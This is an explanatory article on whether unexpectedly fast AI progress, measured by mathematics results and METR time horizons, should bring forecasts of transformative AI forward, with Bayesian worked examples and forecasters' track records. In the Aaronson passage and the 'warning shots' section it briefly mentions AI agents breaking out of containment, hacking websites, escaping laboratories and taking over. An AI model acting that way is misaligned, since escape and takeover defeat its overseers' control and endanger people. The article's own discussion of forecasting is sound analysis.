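# Rapid AI progress as a warning: whether surprising capability gains mean transformative AI will come sooner

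## What is the argument that fast AI progress is a warning?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does something years earlier than expected, some observers conclude that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, will also arrive sooner than they had thought. Others reply that the system passed a narrow test, that its score leaves out too much, or that people should have prepared without waiting for such signs. The dispute intensified in 2026, when AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

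In September of that year the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalled what he and his most sceptical colleagues would have said twenty years earlier. They thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligence could take over the world without warning. They would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AI solved major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Aaronson wrote the post days after news that an OpenAI model, building on an approach of human mathematicians, had solved one of those problems. It proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, a smooth starting state with a smooth external force can develop a singularity in finite time. Aaronson argued that by the sceptics'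 own standard, it was now time to panic.

In much of the post, Aaronson complains about people who keep changing the test for AI. He describes a "neverending shell game" in which someone dismisses the latest result as something nobody ever doubted, names a further feat that would really change their mind, and dismisses that too when AI achieves it. He suggests imagining that the news of recent weeks had been sent back twenty years, and asking whether one's earlier self would have seen in it the start of a "Singularity", a runaway acceleration of progress by machines. He answers yes. This appeal to consistency is a strong argument against anyone who named the test in advance, but it does not by itself show when anything will happen.

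There have been many such tests. Edgar Allan Poe held that no pure machine could play chess, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Fortune (2026) recounts that in mid-2025 AI models first solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was enough for a gold medal, which a panel of forecasters with strong records had given a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025. In a February 2026 challenge described in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), entrants had a week to set their models on ten research-level questions, and the models solved more than half. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution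 of prime numbers. He had worked on it with the company's model Claude for about six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's maintainers certified it the next day.

People had proposed several of these feats as signs that human-level AI was close, but they never agreed on any of them, and most drew no such conclusion when the feats came. Aaronson would call that evasion, but it can also be learning. In an exchange reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter (August 2026), a commentator thought people were partly moving the goalposts and partly discovering that they had been wrong about what would count as strong evidence. Chess is a fair example of such a discovery. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory gave little reason to expect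 a machine that could draft a contract. That reasoning applies less to the models of 2026, since a single system writes code, proves theorems and answers questions on almost any subject.

### From a surprise to a date

Aaronson goes from the news to alarm in one step. Written out, the inference has four:

1. An AI system did some task X earlier than forecasters expected.
2. Those forecasters relied on a general picture of how fast AI improves.
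3. Their error therefore shows that the general picture was too slow.
4. So people should expect transformative AI sooner than they did.

A forecast from January 2026 illustrates these steps. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, predicted how models would do by December on METR's benchmark, a fixed set of software tasks used to score AI systems. METR expresses the results as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying professionals to attempt it, and then fit a curve that gives a model's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures how difficult the work is, though people often mistake it for how long an AI can work alone.

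The longest horizon on record that January was about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, a trend that pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In February METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) abandoned the forecast ten months early and guessed that the longest horizon would pass 100 hours by December. Cotra took the surprising result as a reason to revise the general picture, judging that the doubling trend was too slow.

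The surprising result that multiplied a forecast about software by four had much less effect on Cotra's view of automated AI research. In January she had put a 10% chance on AI systems doing all AI research by the end of the year, with no humans necessary. Other forecasters told her that this seemed a bit high. After the surprise, she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that 10% felt about right again. She said complete automation would still take "research judgment" and creativity, at which AI systems remained worse than people, and she thought it much more likely within three to five years.

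Others have gone all the way to the fourth step. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, reports a change of mind over three months. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. By November, Patel expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. A main reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already does well, and that once AI systems do this research, they would fit years of progress into one. The argument relies on this acceleration rather than on assuming that progress in mathematics will carry over directly to every other field.

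### Which step the critics deny

Some critics doubt that the surprise was as large as it looked. METR's 12-hour time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the bottom of that range is barely above the January record of 4 hours 49 minutes, set by Claude Opus 4.5. That record was also uncertain, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026). Cotra responded that the new model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Another worry is that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

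One can also accept that the result was surprising but deny that the forecast rested on a general view of AI progress. Someone who gave long odds against an Olympiad gold medal may have been thinking about geometry problems, or may hardly have thought about it at all. Such an error is evidence about the forecaster, but only weak evidence about the pace of AI. The sceptics in Aaronson's story are an odd case because they gave no dates, claiming instead that certain events would come before an AI takeover. When those events happen, they remove a reason for calm, but they do not show that anyone misjudged the speed of progress.

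The most common objection in 2026, aimed at the third step, is that being wrong about mathematics and code does not make forecasters wrong about AI in general. Both fields are full of verifiable tasks, whose results a person or a computer can check quickly and reliably, as with a formal proof or a program that comes with tests. Developers can use these checks to train a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for each success. Ease of checking matters a great deal even within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast 50% time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but horizons more like hours or days at 90% reliability.

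Models do worse on tasks whose results are hard to check. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time-horizon measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models may also be weaker at the parts of mathematics that are hard to check. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge in August 2026, said that the company's model was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures.

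The last step in the argument is from a faster pace to an earlier transformation. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes sceptics who accept that AI is improving rapidly. Compared with Patel, they expect slower feedback from AI research, more uneven abilities in very capable AI, and more gradual social change. Williams broadly sympathises with them but concedes that none of their arguments is decisive, so they must allow that they may be wrong. He also concedes that their best arguments concern the speed and scale of change and do not dispute its direction.

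### More capable, faster, nearer

A surprising capability gain might support three different conclusions: that AI is more capable today than people thought, that it is improving faster than they thought, and that transformative AI is nearer than they thought. Part of the confusion comes from treating these as the same conclusion, because evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

An unexpectedly good score is direct evidence about current capability, but it may show only that earlier tests underrated the models or that the task was easier for a machine than it looked. Estimating the pace of progress requires a series of measurements. Williams cites METR's, in which time horizons on certain software tasks have doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. Estimating a date also requires an estimate of how much is still missing and some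 reason to think that the abilities now improving are the missing ones. If transformative AI requires the kind of judgment that the models METR tested lacked, faster gains in coding bring it closer only to the extent that they help produce that judgment. The estimated date can also change without any surprise in capability, for instance if someone comes to believe that a transformation requires less than they had thought.

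It also matters what "transformative AI" means. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also listed more specific ways to qualify. AI could be able to do everything human scientists do in developing the technology behind such a transition. It could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or an AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could drive the transition itself. This is a very high bar. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, found that most readers imagined something much smaller, and corrected them by charting six measures of human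 power and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution exceeds those around the Black Death and the two world wars.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, though definitions vary by author. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes as its standard the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and adapts the test batteries that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with very uneven results across abilities. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as the Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* explains, and Karnofsky deliberately left room for systems that transform the world while lacking many human abilities. The narrowness objection may therefore be weaker against transformative AI than against AGI, since a system with superhuman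 skill in a few sciences might fall far short of AGI and still be transformative, if they were the right sciences.

A person's timeline is a probability distribution over when a stated level of AI will arrive. People usually quote only its median, the date by which they give that level even odds of arriving. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for one milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. It is well short of Patel's superintelligence and is not transformative AI either, so the two people's dates can't be compared directly.

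### Warning shots, fire alarms and jumps

Writers on AI safety mostly use "warning shot" for a harmful but limited incident that alerts people to a danger, such as an AI system trying to break out of a laboratory. Some also use it for a capability surprise, a gain that came earlier than a stated forecast and that they read as a sign of what is coming. Aaronson's old list included both kinds, the escaping agents and the solved problems. An escape attempt is evidence about how AI systems behave and how well their developers control them, and it can happen with a fairly weak model. A harmless event, such as an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, would be evidence about what AI can do.

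A fire alarm, in the sense Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the term in 2017, creates common knowledge that the time to act has come. Everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it, so nobody need fear looking foolish by acting. According to AISafety.info's *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an Olympiad gold medal would have been a fire alarm if people had widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow, but they had not. Strong evidence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a fire alarm. Aaronson's complaint amounts to saying that strong evidence arrived in 2026 and many people still don't treat it as an alarm.

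A discontinuity is a jump in capability well above the earlier trend, whereas a capability surprise is relative to someone's forecast. Steady exponential growth will keep surprising a forecaster who expects it to level off, even though the data contain no jump. A discontinuity will surprise even forecasters who extrapolated the trend.

On a rival view, we should respond to that possibility by preparing for sudden jumps now, without waiting to settle the date. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate Patel published, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, and the researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. Both held that the world needs a workable plan in either case.

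## When is a surprise evidence for an earlier date?

A capability surprise is evidence for an earlier date only if it was more probable in a world where transformative AI comes soon than in one where it comes late. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, turns this into arithmetic. To get the new probability of a hypothesis, take its old probability, multiply by how probable the evidence was if the hypothesis is true, and divide by how probable the evidence was overall. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

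P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, and P(H | E) is its probability after the evidence. P(E) is the sum of P(E | H) × P(H) over all the hypotheses.

Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance of arriving in 5 to 20 years, and a 30% chance of arriving later. Then an AI system masters a hard benchmark earlier than expected. They think this early result had a probability of 0.60 if transformative AI is less than 5 years away, 0.30 if it is 5 to 20 years away, and 0.15 if it is further off. Multiplying these by the original probabilities gives 0.12, 0.15 and 0.045, which add up to 0.315. Dividing each product by 0.315 gives new probabilities of about 38%, 48% and 14%, so the chance of arrival within 5 years has almost doubled.

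If the benchmark had less to do with transformative AI, so that the three probabilities were 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25, the same steps would give about 24%, 51% and 25%. The person's estimates would hardly change.

| Arrival of transformative AI | Belief before | Probability of the early result (first case) | Belief after | Probability of the early result (second case) | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
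| Within 5 years | 20% | 0.60 | 38% | 0.35 | 24% |
| In 5 to 20 years | 50% | 0.30 | 48% | 0.30 | 51% |
| Later | 30% | 0.15 | 14% | 0.25 | 25% |

The two results were about equally surprising, with overall probabilities of 31.5% and 29.5%. They differ in the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. The ratio between the earliest and latest arrival is 4 for the first result and 1.4 for the second. If the three probabilities in the first case were all ten times smaller, the result would have an overall probability of about 3%, but the updated beliefs would still be 38%, 48% and 14%. The size of a surprise therefore matters less than how much its probability differs between the hypotheses, and a very surprising result that is equally probable under all of them is no evidence about the date.

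The probabilities are hard to choose because they depend on why the AI system succeeded. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported that models were completing software projects that would take a person months or years. He thought the main reason was that the models could write tests and keep improving their work against them. A commenter on Redwood Research's post suggested another reason, that such projects are easy to split up and delegate. The commenter did not expect equally impressive results on work that would be hard to divide among a giant team whose members each knew little about the whole. If that is right, the success was fairly probable even if transformative AI is far off, and the likelihood ratio is closer to 1. The commenter still thought the ratio was above 1, and agreed that recent developments pointed to shorter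 timelines.

### Expecting to change one's mind

Bayes' rule also requires a person's belief before the evidence arrives to equal the average of their possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is. In the first case above, there was a 31.5% chance that the benchmark would fall early, which would raise the probability of arrival within five years to 38%, and a 68.5% chance that it would not, which would lower the probability to about 12%. The weighted average is 20%, the probability the person started with.

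Today's probability must always equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later, a principle called conservation of expected evidence. As *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains, a small chance of strong evidence in one direction has to offset a large chance of weak evidence in the other. Someone who expects to be more confident next year, on average, that transformative AI will arrive by 2031 should therefore be more confident now.

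The words "on average" matter because the direction of a revision can be predictable, though people often think the principle rules this out. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith corrects this misreading in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, an essay from May 2023. Someone who is 99% sure which candidate won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should expect to become surer. They have a 99% chance of going up by one point and a 1% chance of going down by 99, which average to zero. In general, Carlsmith thinks, people should expect the evidence to move them towards what they already believe. Those who think AI is no great danger should expect to become less worried over the years, and if they keep becoming more worried, their estimates are probably wrong.

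Carlsmith's essay is about the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, not dates, but it describes the same mistake. After OpenAI released GPT-4, many people who had not been worried about AI became much more worried. Carlsmith thinks that reaction is reasonable for anyone who had not expected AI to improve so much so soon, but he doubts that it is for people who had expected the improvement, including himself.

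He gives the example of a future model, GPT-6. Suppose I am 80% confident that it will be "scary smart", and that if it is, I will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. My probability today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But GPT-6 is far away and abstract, so I guess that even a scary-smart GPT-6 would only take me to 20%, and my answer today is 18%. When the model arrives and I see what it can do, I jump to 50%, even though I had expected it to be scary smart.

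Such a person could predictably lose money. Carlsmith imagines a ticket that pays $100 in the event of catastrophe. The person believes a scary-smart GPT-6 would make the ticket worth $20, so they agree to sell it for $30 if that model appears. When it does, they value the ticket at $50 and have to sell it at a loss.

He explains the mistake by saying that people can believe something without its feeling real to them. Young men going to war may know that they will probably watch friends die, and still be unprepared for it. His own, smaller example is from 2023, when he read a paper in which 25 AI characters in a simulated town organised a Valentine's Day party, and he became more inclined to think that he lived in a simulation. Yet a friend had told him months earlier that such things were coming, and he had not doubted it.

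He had also made the mistake in print. In a 2021 report he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply that the chance of catastrophe would be only about 8% if such AI did arrive. On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened than that if he faced machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion. Soon afterwards he more than doubled his 5% estimate.

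Conservation also limits large increases. If someone's probability is p, the chance that it will ever grow x times as large is at most 1/x, since otherwise that possibility alone would push the average of their possible future probabilities above p. Someone who puts 2% on transformative AI by 2031 must therefore think it at most 20% likely that they will ever reach 10%. Carlsmith uses this limit against people who say they will take the risk seriously once it is academically respectable, for example after a paper in *Nature*. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and it would raise their probability above 1%, their probability today should be above 0.1%.

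Some steady rises in worry are consistent with the rule. In an example Carlsmith takes from Katja Grace, you are floating down a river and think it 80% likely that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is now 8%. You will probably see no sign, and your chance of dying will then rise to 10%. In the same way, someone who thinks AGI is likely this century and only slightly dangerous should expect to worry somewhat more as it approaches. But the river case only justifies a rise of two percentage points, not a jump to 50%.

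The frightened reaction might be the mistaken one. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that they will think a crash much more likely once on board, but they shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. Carlsmith replies that whether to trust a future reaction is a judgement call. He usually trusts his future self, who will have seen more, and he would do the same if that future self saw the new machine and felt relieved. He also doesn't want anyone to defend an old estimate for the sake of consistency. If it was far too low, he recommends that they "just say oops". The principle is most useful as a test of a current estimate. You can imagine next year's likely headlines, ask what you would believe after reading them, and check whether the average matches what you believe now.

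### If arrival were like rolling a die

All this assumes that AI's progress carries information about when transformative AI will arrive. On one simple model it carries none. Imagine someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before the first roll, the expected wait is 20 rolls. After fifty failures it is still 20, and it is still 20 just before the roll that ends the game. The player knows in advance that the last forecast will be badly wrong and can do nothing about it, because no roll carries any information about the next. If N is the number of rolls until the first 1, then

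P(N > m + n | N > m) = P(N > n) = (19/20)ⁿ

so having already waited m rolls makes no difference to the chance of waiting n more.

If transformative AI depended on a single insight that could occur to someone at any time, ordinary progress would not be evidence about the date. AI systems might do better on benchmarks every month, but they would do so whether the insight was one year away or thirty, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. That would not make transformative AI any more distant. If the insight is like rolling a 1 on a twenty-sided die, there is slightly more than an even chance of it within the next 14 rolls, however many rolls have already passed without one.

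The player's forecast is also consistent with conservation of expected evidence, even though each failure moves the expected end of the game one roll later. Each roll also has a one-in-twenty chance of ending the game at once, and the large revision that would cause balances the many small ones in the other direction.

The first difference between AI and the die is that nobody knows the odds for AI. Open Philanthropy modelled the development of AGI as a series of trials with an unknown chance of success, so that each failure is evidence that the problem is hard. The forecaster chooses when the trials began, what counts as a trial, the chance of success on the first trial (p), and a number of "virtual successes" (v), which controls how quickly failures change the estimate. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is v / (v/p + n). With p at one in twenty and v at 1, twenty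 failures halve the chance to one in forty. Laplace's rule, the classic formula for such problems, sets p at one half, which Open Philanthropy considers implausibly high. This version of the model still does not use benchmarks. Its only evidence is that AGI has not arrived yet, which can only lower the chance of success on the next trial.

A capability gain can bring the date closer only if there are steps to complete along the way. If the game ends with the third 1, the expected wait at the start is 60 rolls, and the first 1 cuts it to 40. The wait falls because the player knows that three are needed. If instead every 1 has the same fixed chance of being the last one required, a 1 that does not end the game leaves the expected wait unchanged. A sceptic can therefore accept that AI has made real breakthroughs and still deny that they bring the date closer, on the grounds that nobody knows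 how many more are needed.

Gradual progress on a measurable quantity fits this picture less well. According to METR, an exponential curve fits time horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line does, and the measurements showed no sign of levelling off. If AI becomes transformative around a particular horizon, which is a large assumption, faster growth does mean an earlier date.

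AI can also change the odds of its own development, because a model that writes good code helps its developers build the next one, whereas a run of high rolls does not help a player roll faster. Redwood Research treats a more useful model both as a sign that later milestones are closer and, separately, as something that speeds up the work of reaching them. The die is still a reasonable model of a missing insight that nobody can yet describe, but it is a poor model of the last few years, in which AI has improved in fairly regular steps and its developers have increasingly used it in their own work.

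### A revision towards later dates

If faster progress than expected should bring the date forward, slower progress should push it back. Greenblatt pushed his estimate back for this reason in August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5. The numbers he gave are for the full automation of AI research and development, a narrower milestone than transformative AI.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says there had been good arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. AI companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and some very large training runs might succeed where earlier ones had gone wrong. The post says it had seemed plausible that models would reach a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August, but METR put GPT-5's at about 2 hours 17 minutes.

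Progress had still sped up, with time horizons doubling about every 210 days over the longer record, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. But Greenblatt thought the 2025 figure might reflect a single jump when OpenAI released o3, with growth since then closer to the older rate. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years, which would bring the 50% horizon to two working weeks around the start of 2028.

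He lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. The 2029 date seemed to require models that could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. He gave that only about a 25% chance, because the length of tasks models can do would have to double every 96 days. Even then, he thought automating research engineering would probably take well over another year, and automating the rest of AI research roughly 3 to 18 months after that.

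Greenblatt's odds of automation by 2029 fell from 1:3 to about 1:6. By the earlier arithmetic, he in effect treated the year's evidence as about half as probable if automation was coming by then as if it was coming later. Some of the probability he took from the early period went to the years 2029 to 2032, which rose from 25% to 30%. He also saw a case for raising his probability for 2033, because steady growth in 2025 was evidence against AI having begun to level off soon after GPT-4 and made a long extrapolation more trustworthy. He thought this mattered, but less than the absence of unusually fast progress. The same observations can thus count against both a very early date and a very late one.

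A commenter on the Redwood Research post worried that Greenblatt was reading too much into one release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, or to match its competitors, rather than to be as capable as possible. Greenblatt replied that GPT-5 was mostly the occasion for writing, and that he had based his revision on the year as a whole. Others went further and treated GPT-5 as proof that AGI was not imminent. Zvi Mowshowitz argued against that view in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, written that September. Jack Clark of Anthropic expected that companies could build powerful AI by the end of 2026, but Mowshowitz thought this very unlikely too.

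Since then, progress has been faster than Greenblatt expected. Doublings every 170 days from GPT-5's level would have given a horizon of about 5 hours in February 2026 and about 15 hours in November 2026. In February, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On Greenblatt's forecast, models would have reached a 40-hour horizon around July 2027.

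The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks along the way. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the long ones. The new tasks also made estimated growth faster, which *METR Time Horizons* describes as the most important news in that update. The measured horizons ran ahead of the forecast, but Naam reports that the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would imply.

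By April 2026 Greenblatt had raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 to perhaps 26%, slightly above his estimate before GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both well exceeded his expectations, but he saw little reason in that to revise his forecast, since some models are bound to be large jumps. Claude Opus 4.6 then exceeded his expectations again, even though he had already seen the other two.

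Greenblatt's revision in August 2025 may still have been sound despite this reversal. The fastest scenarios had done badly on the evidence he had then, and a sound revision can turn out to be in the wrong direction. But the reversal does suggest that such estimates deserve little weight. Greenblatt calls his guesses unstable on reflection and says that he shifted noticeably towards later dates in a single week, just from thinking about the question more.

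### Miscounting the evidence

Someone who applies Bayes' rule correctly to each result can still combine the results wrongly, most easily by counting only the surprises. Suppose ten benchmarks each have the probabilities in the first example and are independent given the arrival date of transformative AI. Three fall early and seven do not. Counting only the three raises the probability of transformative AI within five years from 20% to 75%, while counting all ten lowers it to below 5%. If transformative AI were that close, about six of the ten should have fallen early, and three is the number to expect if it is 5 to 20 years away.

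News coverage encourages this mistake, because a benchmark that AI fails to master on schedule is not news. The remedy is to write forecasts down and score all of them. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, Ajeya Cotra reviewed her qualitative predictions for the year after deciding that one had clearly failed. She had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but by the summer AI systems were proving dozens of theorems. She found that failure more ambiguous than she had assumed, and she scored all ten predictions, not just the one that had caught her attention. Similarly, in April Greenblatt listed the evidence he had seen against shorter timelines in the same months. In his experience, models still had poor judgement in many fields, and their judgement was improving more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks.

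METR's November update also contained both kinds of evidence, longer horizons and poor results on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that the poor results did not surprise the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. A result that someone fully expected gives them little reason to change their mind, but it still belongs in the record. Anyone who expected the models to do well on those tasks should have revised their forecast towards a later date.

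People also tend to count related results as if they were independent. Suppose that a model masters a second benchmark early, and that this again had probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.15 under the three hypotheses. Applying Bayes' rule twice raises the chance of arrival within five years from 20% to 38% and then to 58%. But if the same new model mastered both benchmarks, the second result was likely once the first had happened. The second update should use the probability of the second result given the first. If those probabilities were 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the second result raises the chance only from 38% to 40%.

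Opinions can overlap in the same way. If several forecasters bring their dates forward after looking at the same chart, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the chart. A commenter on *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* said that everyone was relying heavily on METR's time horizons. The commenter thought these were the best data available for extrapolation, but that they were a single data set and might not mean what people took them to mean.

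Finally, forecasters can count a trend twice if their forecast already includes it. Someone who worked out a date by assuming that horizons double every four months should not move that date when horizons double in four months. The new measurement may make them more confident that the trend will last, but the date already assumes it will. The error is harder to spot when the trend is an acceleration. Many forecasters expect progress to speed up as AI takes over more of AI research. When progress does speed up, they may be tempted to move their dates earlier twice, once because AI is further along than they thought and again because it is improving faster. Greenblatt warns against this in a footnote to his April post. He had always expected progress to accelerate on the way to full automation, and his timeline already included that.

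A result that arrives exactly on schedule can also justify an earlier date. Greenblatt had expected that at some point each doubling of the time horizon would become easier than the last. He notes that if this had begun at his median date for it, his timeline would still have shortened. He had allowed for many ways progress might be much slower, and an on-time result would have ruled some of them out. This is consistent with conservation of expected evidence, which applies to probabilities and averages but not to medians.

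One can check for double counting by calculating how far the new evidence alone would move the date. A reader did this for Greenblatt's forecast in the comments on AI Futures Project's update of early 2026. The reader calculated that, at the latest rate of growth, models would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability in February 2029, only about six months sooner than Greenblatt had forecast after GPT-5. Yet Greenblatt had moved his median for full automation by two years. The reader asked whether he now expected a faster step from month-long tasks to full automation, or still faster doublings. Either could justify the other eighteen months if there was evidence for it beyond the growth that already accounted for the first six.

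## How well have forecasters predicted AI progress?

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and programming, and by 2026 some of their predictions were off by decades. Their record on other questions is better. They came close on several benchmarks, overestimated progress on a few, and have so far been about right in predicting that AI would have little effect on employment and economic growth.

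### The contests of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks over the next four years. His research group had built one of them, MATH, from mathematics contest problems, and the best system at the time solved 6.9% of it. Professional forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, predicted a best score of 12.7% by June 2022. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported an actual score of 50.3%, from a paper released on the day the question closed. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected it even that soon, since most people would get fewer than half the problems right.

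The forecasters also predicted 57.1% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the best system scored 68%. They had considered both results very unlikely. AI also improved somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark, but more slowly than they expected at classifying images altered to fool it.

Hypermind's forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, spread over four years. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a range they could give. So Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, which worked without that limit. The MATH score AI reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse. When his group published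 MATH, at least one person told him it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

The next round went better. Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022, and a year later both results fell well within his ranges. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked himself about level with the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, followed by AI experts from a separate tournament, that tournament's superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting world events), and then the Hypermind forecasters. The experts did much better than those he had spoken to informally the year before. He thought this was partly because they had to write down numbers and could win a little money for being right.

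That tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had answers. Four were about AI, covering scores on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY, and the date of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On these four, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts had given them 24.6%. For the Olympiad outcome, superforecasters had given 2.3% and AI experts 8.6%.

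Forecasters in the same tournament were too optimistic about some other technologies, which suggests they weren't simply cautious about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in neither group beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or one that assumed no change.

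### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI scored 421 people who had answered a survey by AI Digest. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Some answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and others after, so the table gives o3's scores where they changed the starting point a lot.

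| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% (o3: 71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (o3: 24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
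| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

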